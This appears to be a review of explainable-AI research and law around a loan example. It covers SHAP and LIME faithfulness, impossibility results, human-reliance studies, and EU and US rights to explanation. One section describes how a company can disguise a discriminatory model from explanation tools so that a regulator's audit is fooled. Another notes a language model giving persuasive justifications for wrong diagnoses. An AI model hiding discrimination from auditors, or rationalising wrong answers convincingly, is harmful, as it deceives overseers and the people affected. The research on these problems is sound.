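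For models nobody designed by hand, the closest available check on an explanation is to change the model's internals and compare the effect with the explanation. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP and integrated gradients this way, by strengthening or weakening each of 116 features from a sparse autoencoder. The attributions had a correlation of about 0.26 to 0.28 with how much a feature mattered, but no significant correlation with the direction of its effect. In the part of the study that used a linear model, that model's own weights did better on direction, with a correlation of 0.41.

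### Models built to look harmless

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, planted a rule and then hid it. They imagined a company that wants to use a discriminatory model but has to let a regulator query it. LIME and SHAP query the model with altered inputs, many of which resemble no real person. The company can exploit this in three steps:

1. Alter the records of real people in the way that LIME or SHAP would.
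2. Train a detector to tell the altered records from the real ones.
3. Use the discriminatory rule for records that look real, and a harmless rule for the rest.

The detector was a random forest. The discriminatory rule used only race (gender in the German credit data), and the harmless rule used a single unrelated input as a decoy. For each dataset, the table shows how often the disguise displaced race or gender as the top-ranked input in the explanations of held-out cases. The last column shows how often the model built to fool SHAP still made the discriminatory decision.

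| Dataset | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Decisions still discriminatory (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (6,172 defendants) | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime (1,994 communities) | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit (1,000 applicants) | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The models built to fool LIME still made all of their discriminatory decisions. In one COMPAS case, LIME's weight for race changed from −0.42 to zero, and the decoy feature was given a weight of 0.42. SHAP was somewhat harder to fool. When the harmless rule combined two decoy features, the models hid their discrimination from SHAP in 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of the communities.

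In a sense, LIME and SHAP described the disguised model correctly, since it did ignore race for the artificial records they tested it on, but those records did not show how it treated real people. When the detector could not tell real records from altered ones, both methods identified race as the most important input. More realistic test records should therefore make the model harder to disguise. *SHLIME* (2025) is one later attempt to defend the two methods against this kind of disguise.

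Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, conclude more broadly that explanations produced after training are "structurally incapable" of certifying that a model's reasoning is fair. This fits the evidence, but a regulator also has other tools, such as a simple table of real decisions by race. Such a table would have exposed the COMPAS version, which rated African-American defendants high-risk and everyone else low-risk. Discrimination through inputs that correlate with race would be harder to find this way.

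### Methods that disagree

Explanations can also mislead when nobody intends to deceive. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The data scientists expected methods to agree on which inputs mattered most, in what order and in which direction, though hardly any expected the numbers to match. One described a loan refusal where, according to one method, a bankruptcy had pushed the decision towards refusal and, according to another, towards approval.

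Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs of methods had fewer than 10% of their top 11 words in common at the same rank. For images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on which large patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of only 0.001 across individual pixels. Disagreement was generally at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression.

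Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with gradients multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The two kinds of method also rank Ana's factors differently. The gradients of her score are 30 for income, 20 for payment history and 10 for debt, so history comes second. Multiplying them by her inputs gives 30, 0 and 10, so history comes last. The plain gradient shows how much a clean history would add to her score, and the product shows that her blemished history added nothing.

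Users may not know whether an explanation is true of the model. In one study, 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions. In 86% of responses, they either resolved disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve them. When explanations disagreed and Kernel SHAP was an option, they chose it about two-thirds of the time.

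*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This would spare users some confusion, but agreement doesn't show that the explanations are true of the model, because two methods can share a flaw, such as testing the model on data about invented people.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for some questions, certain attributions can't guarantee better answers than guessing. The questions concern how a model behaves near a particular case. For example, would a slightly higher income raise this applicant's score or lower it? The theorem makes three main assumptions:

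- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the reference data.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.
- **A rich model class:** the model could combine any behaviour near the case with a wide choice of piecewise linear shapes elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

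SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. The inputs must also take many values, and some of the reference data must lie outside the neighbourhood in question.

Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide which of two behaviours a model has. *Sensitivity* is the lowest probability of recognising the first behaviour in any model that has it, and *specificity* is the same for the second. The theorem states that, for every possible decision rule,

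specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin achieves 50% on both. A rule that always recognises the first behaviour will, for some models, never recognise the second.

The proof constructs two models with opposite behaviour and the same attribution. Suppose an applicant earns £50,000, a reference applicant earns £20,000, and both models depend only on income. Both give the applicant 60 points and the reference applicant 40, but at £50,000 the score is still rising in one model and falling in the other, where it peaks at £45,000. Completeness gives income an attribution of +20 in both models, so nobody can tell from the attribution whether a raise would help. Averaging over many reference applicants doesn't prevent this, because a flexible enough model can be adjusted at incomes far from £50,000 to produce the required average. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs, since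 the other inputs can contribute nothing.

An attribution of zero is no more reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured benefit of a cancer treatment. The theorem shows that Shapley values near zero don't justify that conclusion.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every model in the class, but attributions could still work for the models that training usually produces. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They checked whether attributions could show if raising an input would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on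 some of the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

Their remedy is to choose the question first and then test the model directly to answer it. Suppose a model's output can change by at most one unit per unit of input, and a developer wants to know whether changing one input by up to 0.05 can move the output by 0.01. Each random query has at least a 40% chance of revealing such an effect, so five queries detect it with a probability of at least 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. The number of queries rises steeply when inputs act together, reaching roughly 20,000 for more than 90% sensitivity with ten inputs. Ana's question needs only one query, because the lender can resubmit her application with a clean payment history.

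### Guarantees for simpler models

Günther and colleagues call an explanation of one case *informative* if it rules out some predictions for other cases that the output alone leaves possible. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, and gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general. SHAP is uninformative even for additive models if their curves can jump anywhere. An applicant would learn exactly how many points her age contributed, but nothing about someone a day older.

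The same methods become informative when the model is simpler. SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth, and gradients are informative if they are bounded and can't change too quickly. A counterfactual is informative however complex the model is, provided it is guaranteed to be the nearest one, because every closer case must then get the original decision. If the search may have missed a closer counterfactual, some of those cases could get a different decision. Lenders could therefore make an explanation more useful by stating how far from the applicant's case it holds.

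The definition is strict, however. An *anchor* is a rule such as "the model refuses 99% of applicants with a late payment in the past year". Günther and colleagues count it as uninformative for deep trees because any particular group of applicants might consist of exceptions. Someone who knows the rule can still predict the model's decision for most such applicants.

Correlated inputs cause a separate problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete (free of ties) at once, and includes a formal version of the proof for the proof checker Lean. If income and car ownership always go together, one training run may produce a model that uses income and the next a model that uses car ownership. A faithful ranking has to change with the model, so it can't be stable. Averaging attributions over many models makes them more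 stable, but income and car ownership then tie, and the average is faithful only if the lender uses all those models to decide.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds that single-input attributions fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and proposes attributing outputs to groups of inputs instead. For Ben, giving income and payment history a single score of 50 would avoid dividing their joint bonus, but would provide less information about each input.

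Shanklin and colleagues conclude that no single test of faithfulness suits every purpose and that the choice depends on what the reader is supposed to learn from the explanation. They examine a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo for choosing the reasons in US credit refusal notices. The procedure compares the refused applicant with an approved one, divides the difference in their scores by the Shapley rule, and reports the largest shares. Suppose the lender that accepts either income or a guarantor requires a score of 70. It refuses an applicant who has neither and also has high debt. Compared with an applicant who has all three advantages, this one is missing 50 points, which the rule divides into 20 for income, 20 for the guarantor and 10 for debt. A notice with room for two reasons would name income and the guarantor. That notice is faithful to how the rule divides the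 gap, but an applicant who fixed both problems would score 60 and be refused again.

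## Whether explanations help people decide

A loan officer who can override the lender's model needs explanations mainly to notice when the model is wrong. Even a perfectly faithful explanation can fail at this, because the officer may not read it or may take its presence as a sign that the model is reliable. Researchers therefore have to test on people whether explanations improve decisions, and the participants usually play the loan officer rather than Ana.

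### Trust, reliance and synergy

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes *trust* as an attitude, roughly the belief that a system will help its user in an uncertain situation. *Reliance* is the behaviour of taking the system's advice. People can distrust a system they have to use, or trust one just because it tends to agree with them. Appropriate reliance is harder to achieve than either, because the user has to tell right advice from wrong.

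Suppose a model advises on 100 loan applications and is correct on 80. Each decision is yes or no, so an officer who overrides wrong advice gets the case right.

| Officer | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 56 | 6 | 70 |
| Trusting | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Discerning | 72 | 4 | 88 |

The trusting officer does better than the sceptical one, but the lender would get the same 80 correct decisions by using the model alone. An explanation that made the sceptical officer trusting would raise accuracy from 70% to 80% without helping the officer recognise the model's errors. If the model were right only half the time, the same change would lower accuracy from 70% to 50%.

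*Human–AI synergy* means that a person and an AI system together do better than either would alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) measures it against the better of the two. If all three officers would get 70 cases right without advice, only the discerning officer achieves synergy.

Final decisions alone can't show whether a model's advice changed anyone's mind, since someone who agrees with the model may have reached the same conclusion without it. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 therefore asked people to decide first, then showed them the model's advice and let them revise their answer.

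### The standard experiment

The standard experiment compares people who decide alone, people who get advice from an AI system, and people who get the same advice with an explanation. The difference between the last two groups is the effect of the explanation.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people went through all three stages for each of up to 16 visual puzzles. In each puzzle, they had to work out the missing panel of a pattern. They knew the AI system was right about 76% of the time. The explanation was either a paragraph from a language model or a heat map.

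| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After seeing the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After seeing the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, and the explanation then raised their confidence but not their accuracy. Some of that extra confidence may have come from looking at the puzzle a third time, which the experiment couldn't rule out because everyone who got a third look also got an explanation. A second experiment avoided this problem by assigning 100 people to separate groups. Those who worked alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and the groups with advice solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding explanations or the AI's probabilities for each answer to the advice made no significant difference, though with only 20 people per group the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

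### Pooling the results

A *meta-analysis* combines many experiments to estimate an average effect. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is the most thorough one on this question, covering 33 studies from 27 articles. To be included, a study had to compare separate groups of people, one of which received advice with explanations, and record how often they chose the right answer. The explanations were feature attributions, counterfactuals or examples.

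Because the tasks differed, Haag expressed effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary.

| Explained advice compared with | Participants | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| The same kind of advice without an explanation | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.52 means that a random person with explained advice outscores a random person without help about 64% of the time. For an effect of 0.09, the figure is about 53%, where 50% would mean no effect. The first comparison mixes the benefit of the explanation with that of the advice, so only the second, which shows a tiny gain, is relevant to whether explanations should be added to a system that already gives advice.

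Even that gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias with a tool designed for randomised trials, which covers problems such as unclear assignment to groups, excluded participants and selective reporting. Compared with plain advice, explanations had an effect of 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns and 0.05 in those with a low risk, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07 and just misses the usual threshold for significance. In the comparison with no help, however, effects were not smaller in studies with a lower risk of bias.

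The type of explanation made no significant difference. The average effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. One type could still be better for a particular task, since the interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21.

Counterfactuals improved people's accuracy in one loan experiment, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), in which 288 people each decided on eight applications. People found counterfactuals harder to understand than other explanations. Feature attributions did not improve accuracy compared with the other kinds of help. Counterfactuals helped mainly when the AI was right, because they made people more willing to follow it. That is useful, but the same thing would happen if the explanations had simply made people more trusting.

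Haag suspects that results vary because explanations suit some tasks better than others. The meta-analysis measured only accuracy, so an explanation that let a loan officer reach the same decisions in half the time would have counted as having no effect.

### Learning from outcomes

In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis of 74 studies that asked whether people and AI systems achieve synergy, meaning that together they do better than either alone. According to Berger and colleagues, who reanalysed the same studies, the combination on average did worse than the better of the two alone. Explanations did not produce synergy. The combination tended to do better when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate. The second case can arise when people, like the sceptical officer, override a good model too often and lose much of its accuracy.

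Berger and colleagues argue that most of these studies gave people no chance to learn when to override the AI. Participants typically attended one session, had no practice and judged a median of 30 cases without being told which answers were right. Only ten of the 74 studies included conditions with *outcome feedback*, in which people learned the correct answer after each case. The reanalysis compared conditions with and without this feedback.

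| Conditions with explanations | Synergy (standard deviations) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| No outcome feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Outcome feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

There was no evidence that feedback mattered when people had no explanations. This fits the idea that explanations are useful as clues whose value people have to learn. For example, an officer might learn that the model is usually wrong when its explanation cites a single old late payment, but only by finding out how such cases turn out.

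The negative estimate is much more certain than the positive one, whose interval includes zero. The positive estimate also rests on at most ten studies, and none of the 74 studies randomly varied whether people got feedback. Studies with feedback may have used tasks that people were already better at. An experiment that randomised both feedback and explanations could show whether feedback changes the effect of explanations.

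Feedback is also harder to provide in lending than in a laboratory. A lender learns only after months or years whether an approved applicant repays, and it never learns whether a refused applicant such as Ana would have repaid. The officer could therefore discover that the model approves too many people of a certain kind, but not that it refuses too many.

### Why people follow wrong advice

One possible reason is that people treat an explanation as a sign of competence. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. An AI system then gave its own answer, and about half the participants also saw SHAP values for the car's features. The researchers manipulated the inputs so that the AI was right only half the time, and they gave participants no feedback. On average, each person switched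 from a right answer to a wrong one about once, and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times.

Explanations made the AI seem more transparent. Matschak and colleagues then used a statistical model to separate the ways in which this impression was related to harmful switches:

| Path from perceived transparency to harmful switches | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.26 |
| Through greater trust in the AI's competence | +0.21 |
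| Through holding the AI responsible for the outcome | +0.22 |
| Total | +0.17 |

So people who found the AI transparent were better at resisting wrong advice in one respect, but their greater trust and weaker sense of responsibility outweighed this benefit. The experiment randomised only whether people saw explanations, so these links are correlations between questionnaire answers and behaviour. People who trust AI more may also be more likely to call it transparent. Seeing an explanation correlated with making harmful switches at only about 0.1, which could be chance in a sample of this size. The experiment therefore supports a plausible mechanism but does not show that explanations made decisions worse.

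Overreliance may also be a reasonable way to save effort. If checking the advice takes as long as doing the task, people may prefer to accept it and risk an occasional mistake. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in 2023 with mazes and a simulated AI that suggested an exit. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made detecting a wrong suggestion much easier than solving the maze. Explanations that were hard to follow did not save this effort. People also relied less on wrong advice when a correct answer earned them more money.

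Medical studies show a similar pattern. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that AI helped clinicians find more cancers and polyps in randomised trials of mammography and colonoscopy, where they can quickly inspect the region the software marks. In the one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, access to a language model did not measurably improve physicians' reasoning, although the model alone did better than they did. The review's hypothesis, which the trial did not test, is that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one.

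The effort of checking might also explain why Cohen and colleagues got a very different result in a third experiment. Eighty people answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. The AI answered six of them correctly.

| Help | Correct answers | AI errors that people corrected |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 27.5% |
| AI's answer and its probabilities for each option | 47.0% | 35.0% |
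| AI's answer and an explanation by a human expert | 55.5% | 36.2% |
| AI's answer and an explanation by a language model | 72.5% | 47.5% |

People can check a written argument step by step against the wording of a logic question, whereas a description of a visual pattern may be harder to check than the pattern itself. People who saw the language model's explanations scored higher than the AI, which scored 60%. No group answered the questions without the AI, so the experiment can't confirm that people and the AI did better together than either would have alone. Even the best group missed more than half of the AI's errors, and each group again had only 20 people.

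If people accept advice because they don't stop to think, another remedy is to make them think first. Buçinca and colleagues tested this approach, called *cognitive forcing*, in 2021 with a task in which people replaced ingredients to make a meal lower in carbohydrates. Some had to choose before they saw the AI's advice, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing an explanation, but people liked them less. Cau and Spano note that participants who enjoy demanding thought generally did better in that study, but they found no such difference in their own loan experiment.

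Making people think before they see an AI's advice doesn't always make them more accurate. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested three ways of delaying advice while people judged whether two photos showed the same person. None significantly improved overall performance. People who could ask for advice were more likely to follow it than people who saw it immediately, whether it was right or wrong, probably because they asked when they were unsure. Those who didn't ask did better when the AI would have been wrong and worse when it would have been right, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

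### Doctors and laypeople

Professionals may use explanations differently from the laypeople in most experiments. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) tested both groups. In the first part, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photos showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was always right about ten of the photos. The table shows by how many percentage points each kind of help raised or lowered participants' accuracy.

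| Help | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Grad-CAM heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images with the same diagnosis | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Explanation by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The language model's explanations gave the best overall results only because the AI's diagnoses were right so often. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, these explanations would do worse than a prediction with no explanation once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%. The language model explained diagnoses it had not made, and it generated justifications for the wrong ones too. For one unusual but harmless mole, its explanation listed uneven shape and colour as signs of melanoma. Most laypeople would have no way to know that harmless moles can also have these features.

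The second part gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the disease in a photo without a list of options. Their first answer was right 11.5% of the time without help, and AI assistance raised this by about 21 points. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports for MIT News that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. It raised their accuracy by 25.8 points, compared with 17.7 for the language model's explanations, but this difference was not statistically significant.

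Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the physicians' expertise. This small change probably overstates their resistance to bad advice, because they got only about one case in nine right and so had few correct answers to lose. A physician who replaced a wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would not have lowered the score. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task gives better support for the role of expertise, because a somewhat larger share of the students than of the physicians were right only when the AI was right.

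The order of presentation also affected the physicians. With the language model's explanations, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher if they saw the AI's diagnosis before making their own. However, the order did not significantly affect final accuracy among physicians or laypeople.

Explanations have helped other clinicians. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes an experiment that deliberately mixed right and wrong recommendations. Clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. This is direct evidence that they relied on the system more appropriately, and it is stronger than evidence that doctors trusted a system more or made better decisions when it was nearly always right.

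### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

Most proposed explanation methods have no evidence of this kind. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 used phrases such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback" in the title or abstract. The researchers read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested an explanation method with people.

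The true share is almost certainly higher, because the search required a word like "user" or "human" just before a word like "test", "experiment" or "interview". It did not include the common phrase "user study", so a paper whose abstract used only that phrase would have counted as having no human evaluation. Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey found a share of 11%, and an earlier survey of 300 papers from top conferences, cited by Suh and colleagues, found user studies in about one in five. Suh and colleagues point out that even if the search undercounted tenfold, only 7% of papers would have tested their methods with people.

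Many of the tests were also weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Many recruited students to evaluate tools meant for doctors or pilots. Research on reliance has the same gap, since 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis examined used novices. Some papers in Suh and colleagues' sample only asked people whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse alternative.

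## What people affected by a decision are owed

Unlike the loan officer, Ana has to live with the decision, and in the European Union she may have a legal right to an explanation. The leading case on what that explanation must contain began with a mobile phone contract for €10 a month.

### The Dun & Bradstreet case

An Austrian phone company refused a contract to a customer known as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her not creditworthy. CK relied on Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, under which people subject to certain automated decisions can request "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to provide this information. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that because of a trade secret it did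 not have to tell CK more than it already had.

So far the agency had told CK that certain socio-demographic data had equal weight in her score. In 2019 a federal court ruled that this did not allow her to understand how the agency had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but the agency disclosed nothing more. When the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling, CK sued again.

The administrative court in Vienna now had to decide exactly what the agency owed her. An expert appointed by the court recommended disclosing the data about CK, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted CK to see a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the explanation. She had good reason to check it, because the information she had received showed very good credit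 standing, but the actual assessment had led to a refusal.

The Vienna court referred the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation of how the automated process works and of its result in their case. The agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, concisely and in plain language, however complex the calculation is. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. A lender with a formula of 5,000 terms therefore could not comply by sending Ana all the weights.

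As an alternative, the Court of Justice suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK to what extent different data would have led to a different result. In Ana's case, the lender could write that with a clean payment history she would have scored 80 and received the loan. That sentence alone might not be enough, because the judgment also requires that people can understand which of their data the system used. Ana's letter would then have to mention her income and debt too, although neither caused the refusal.

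The words "actually applied" also count against explanations that only approximate the model. The surrogate that gave Ana and Ben 65 points each would describe a procedure the lender never used. The Court of Justice applied the same standard to CK's contradictory information. If the actual assessment differed from the result the agency had attributed to equal weighting, the agency had to explain how it reached the actual assessment.

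### Trade secrets and the problem of checking

If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person gets to see. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. Górski reports that courts in the United States accepted that COMPAS was proprietary and could remain unexplained, provided the decision had a separate rationale.

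The judgment helps CK less in finding out whether an explanation is true. The Court of Justice pointed out that she can check her personal data under the general right of access, but it did not adopt the expert's proposal to show her other scores. An applicant who suspects that the company has misdescribed its model will usually need an authority or a court to investigate. The judgment came more than five years after the federal court ruled in CK's favour.

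National courts had previously demanded less. Górski describes rulings by an Amsterdam appeal court and the Austrian Federal Administrative Court that required companies to disclose only how much each factor weighed across all cases. Ana would learn from such a global explanation that income generally matters most, but not that payment history decided her case. Giving only a global explanation is hard to reconcile with the 2025 judgment, which covers the individual's result.

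### When a score counts as the decision

Dun & Bradstreet only produced a score, and the phone company made the decision. Article 15(1)(h) applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. Dun & Bradstreet could therefore have replied that it had not made a decision, and the phone company could have replied that it did not know how the score worked.

The Court of Justice had suspended CK's case until it addressed this problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, the German credit agency. According to Górski, it ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

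If an outside agency had supplied Ana's score and the lender automatically refused everyone below 70, the agency would have made an automated decision about her. If instead a loan officer read each file and often departed from the score, the agency probably would not have made such a decision, and Ana would lose this particular right. Many real cases fall in between. An officer who approves hundreds of recommendations a day and changes two of them formally makes every decision, but a court could still find that the lender draws strongly on the score.

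### Three overlapping rights

Two newer EU laws also give people a right to an explanation, with different conditions.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A decision based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A decision based on the output of a listed high-risk AI system, with significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
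| **Who must explain** | The organisation responsible for the data processing, which may be a scoring agency | The lender | The organisation using the system |
| **Content** | The logic involved, its significance and the expected consequences | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
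| **Date** | May 2018 | 20 November 2026 | 2 August 2026, with an open question about high-risk systems |

The Consumer Credit Directive is the most useful of the three for Ana. It requires only that automated processing be involved, so she keeps her right even if a loan officer makes the final decision. She can also ask for human intervention, give her side of the story and request a review. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), member states had until 20 November 2025 to write the directive into national law, and its provisions take effect a year later.

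Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation only where other EU law does not. Górski concludes that the directive applies instead for credit. Article 86 is likely to matter more for other uses on the Act's list, such as recruitment. If a recruiter reads an AI system's ranking but then makes a genuine choice, a rejected applicant may have no claim to an explanation under the GDPR, because a person decided. The applicant could still use Article 86 to ask the employer what part the system played.

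It is unclear whether the applicant can do this yet. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and the date for Article 86 has not changed. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, an amendment adopted in June postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for systems on this list. Those sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and most of the duties of their providers and users. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems. The timeline does not address whether people can rely on Article 86 before the classification rules apply.

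### Refusal notices in the United States

US law gives refused borrowers a narrower but more automatic right. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that takes *adverse action*, such as refusing a loan, must state its specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. This duty covers both human and automated decisions. It comes from the statute and its implementing regulation, so it still applies if an agency withdraws its guidance.

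*Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives an example of a refusal that cites "insufficient credit history and high debt-to-income ratio". The applicant learns the reasons but not how much history she needed, or whether fixing one problem would have been enough. The paper argues that she can understand the decision but cannot challenge it. In CK's case, the Court of Justice of the European Union suggested telling her how different data would have changed the result, as summarised in *Automated credit assessment* (2025). But CK had to ask for her explanation and then fight for it in court.

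### Whether existing methods meet these duties

No law discussed here names SHAP, counterfactuals or any other technique, so companies must work out which ones comply. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) derived requirements for explanations from several areas of European and German law, including data protection, product liability and fiduciary duties. Each area required different properties, and existing methods fell short, especially in the correctness of explanations and in estimates of how much confidence those explanations deserve. According to SmarterArticles, a 2026 review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that research meant to connect law with explainable AI mostly fails to do so.

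For *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) contacted about 30 legal experts on the GDPR and automated decisions. Nine completed a questionnaire, and the researchers conducted six interviews. The experts played a bank's internal legal adviser and reviewed explanations for two refused customers. The model, a random forest that was right about 82% of the time, had wrongly classified one of them as high-risk.

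Every expert saw a global SHAP chart of the model's most influential inputs and two of three kinds of local explanation. The three kinds were SHAP values for the customer, a list of counterfactuals from the DiCE method, and a pair of rules from the LORE method, one that led to the refusal and another that would have led to approval.

| Explanation | Experts | Lets the customer contest the decision? | Lets the customer check that it was lawful and fair? |
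|---|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP | 9 | No | No |
| Local SHAP | 8 | Evenly divided | No |
| DiCE | 6 | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| LORE | 4 | Half said no, half were unsure | Opinions varied |

With so few experts, one or two different answers could change the entries for DiCE and LORE. The doubts about lawfulness are more informative, because experts had them across methods and they have an obvious cause. Whether a lender discriminates depends on how it treats other applicants, and an explanation of one customer's result contains no information about them. One expert thought the counterfactuals would "make a customer happy" but did not help assess discrimination.

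The experts also found the explanations hard to understand, even though several had read research on the subject or worked with AI regulation. They preferred explanations of the individual case to explanations of the whole model, and several asked for plain text instead of charts. They gave much the same answers about the customer the model had got wrong and the one it had got right.

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as stability and brevity. For each part of the Act, they then judged which properties were mandatory (weighted 1), preferable (0.75) or partly required (0.5). A method's score is the average of its results for faithfulness, robustness and simplicity, with a maximum of 1. The table applies their formula for Article 86 to their published ratings.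 Anchors are single short rules, while RuleSHAP uses SHAP values to help build a set of rules.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Simplicity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP ranks first because both of its faithfulness ratings are 5, the maximum. Those ratings are generous, since SHAP performed close to random guessing in tests by Bilodeau and colleagues. If both were 3, SHAP would score 0.67 and no longer rank first. Sovrano and colleagues showed that changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not alter the rankings, but the result depends much more on the ratings than on the weights. ChatGPT produced the first estimates, and the researchers changed every one after reviewing the literature.

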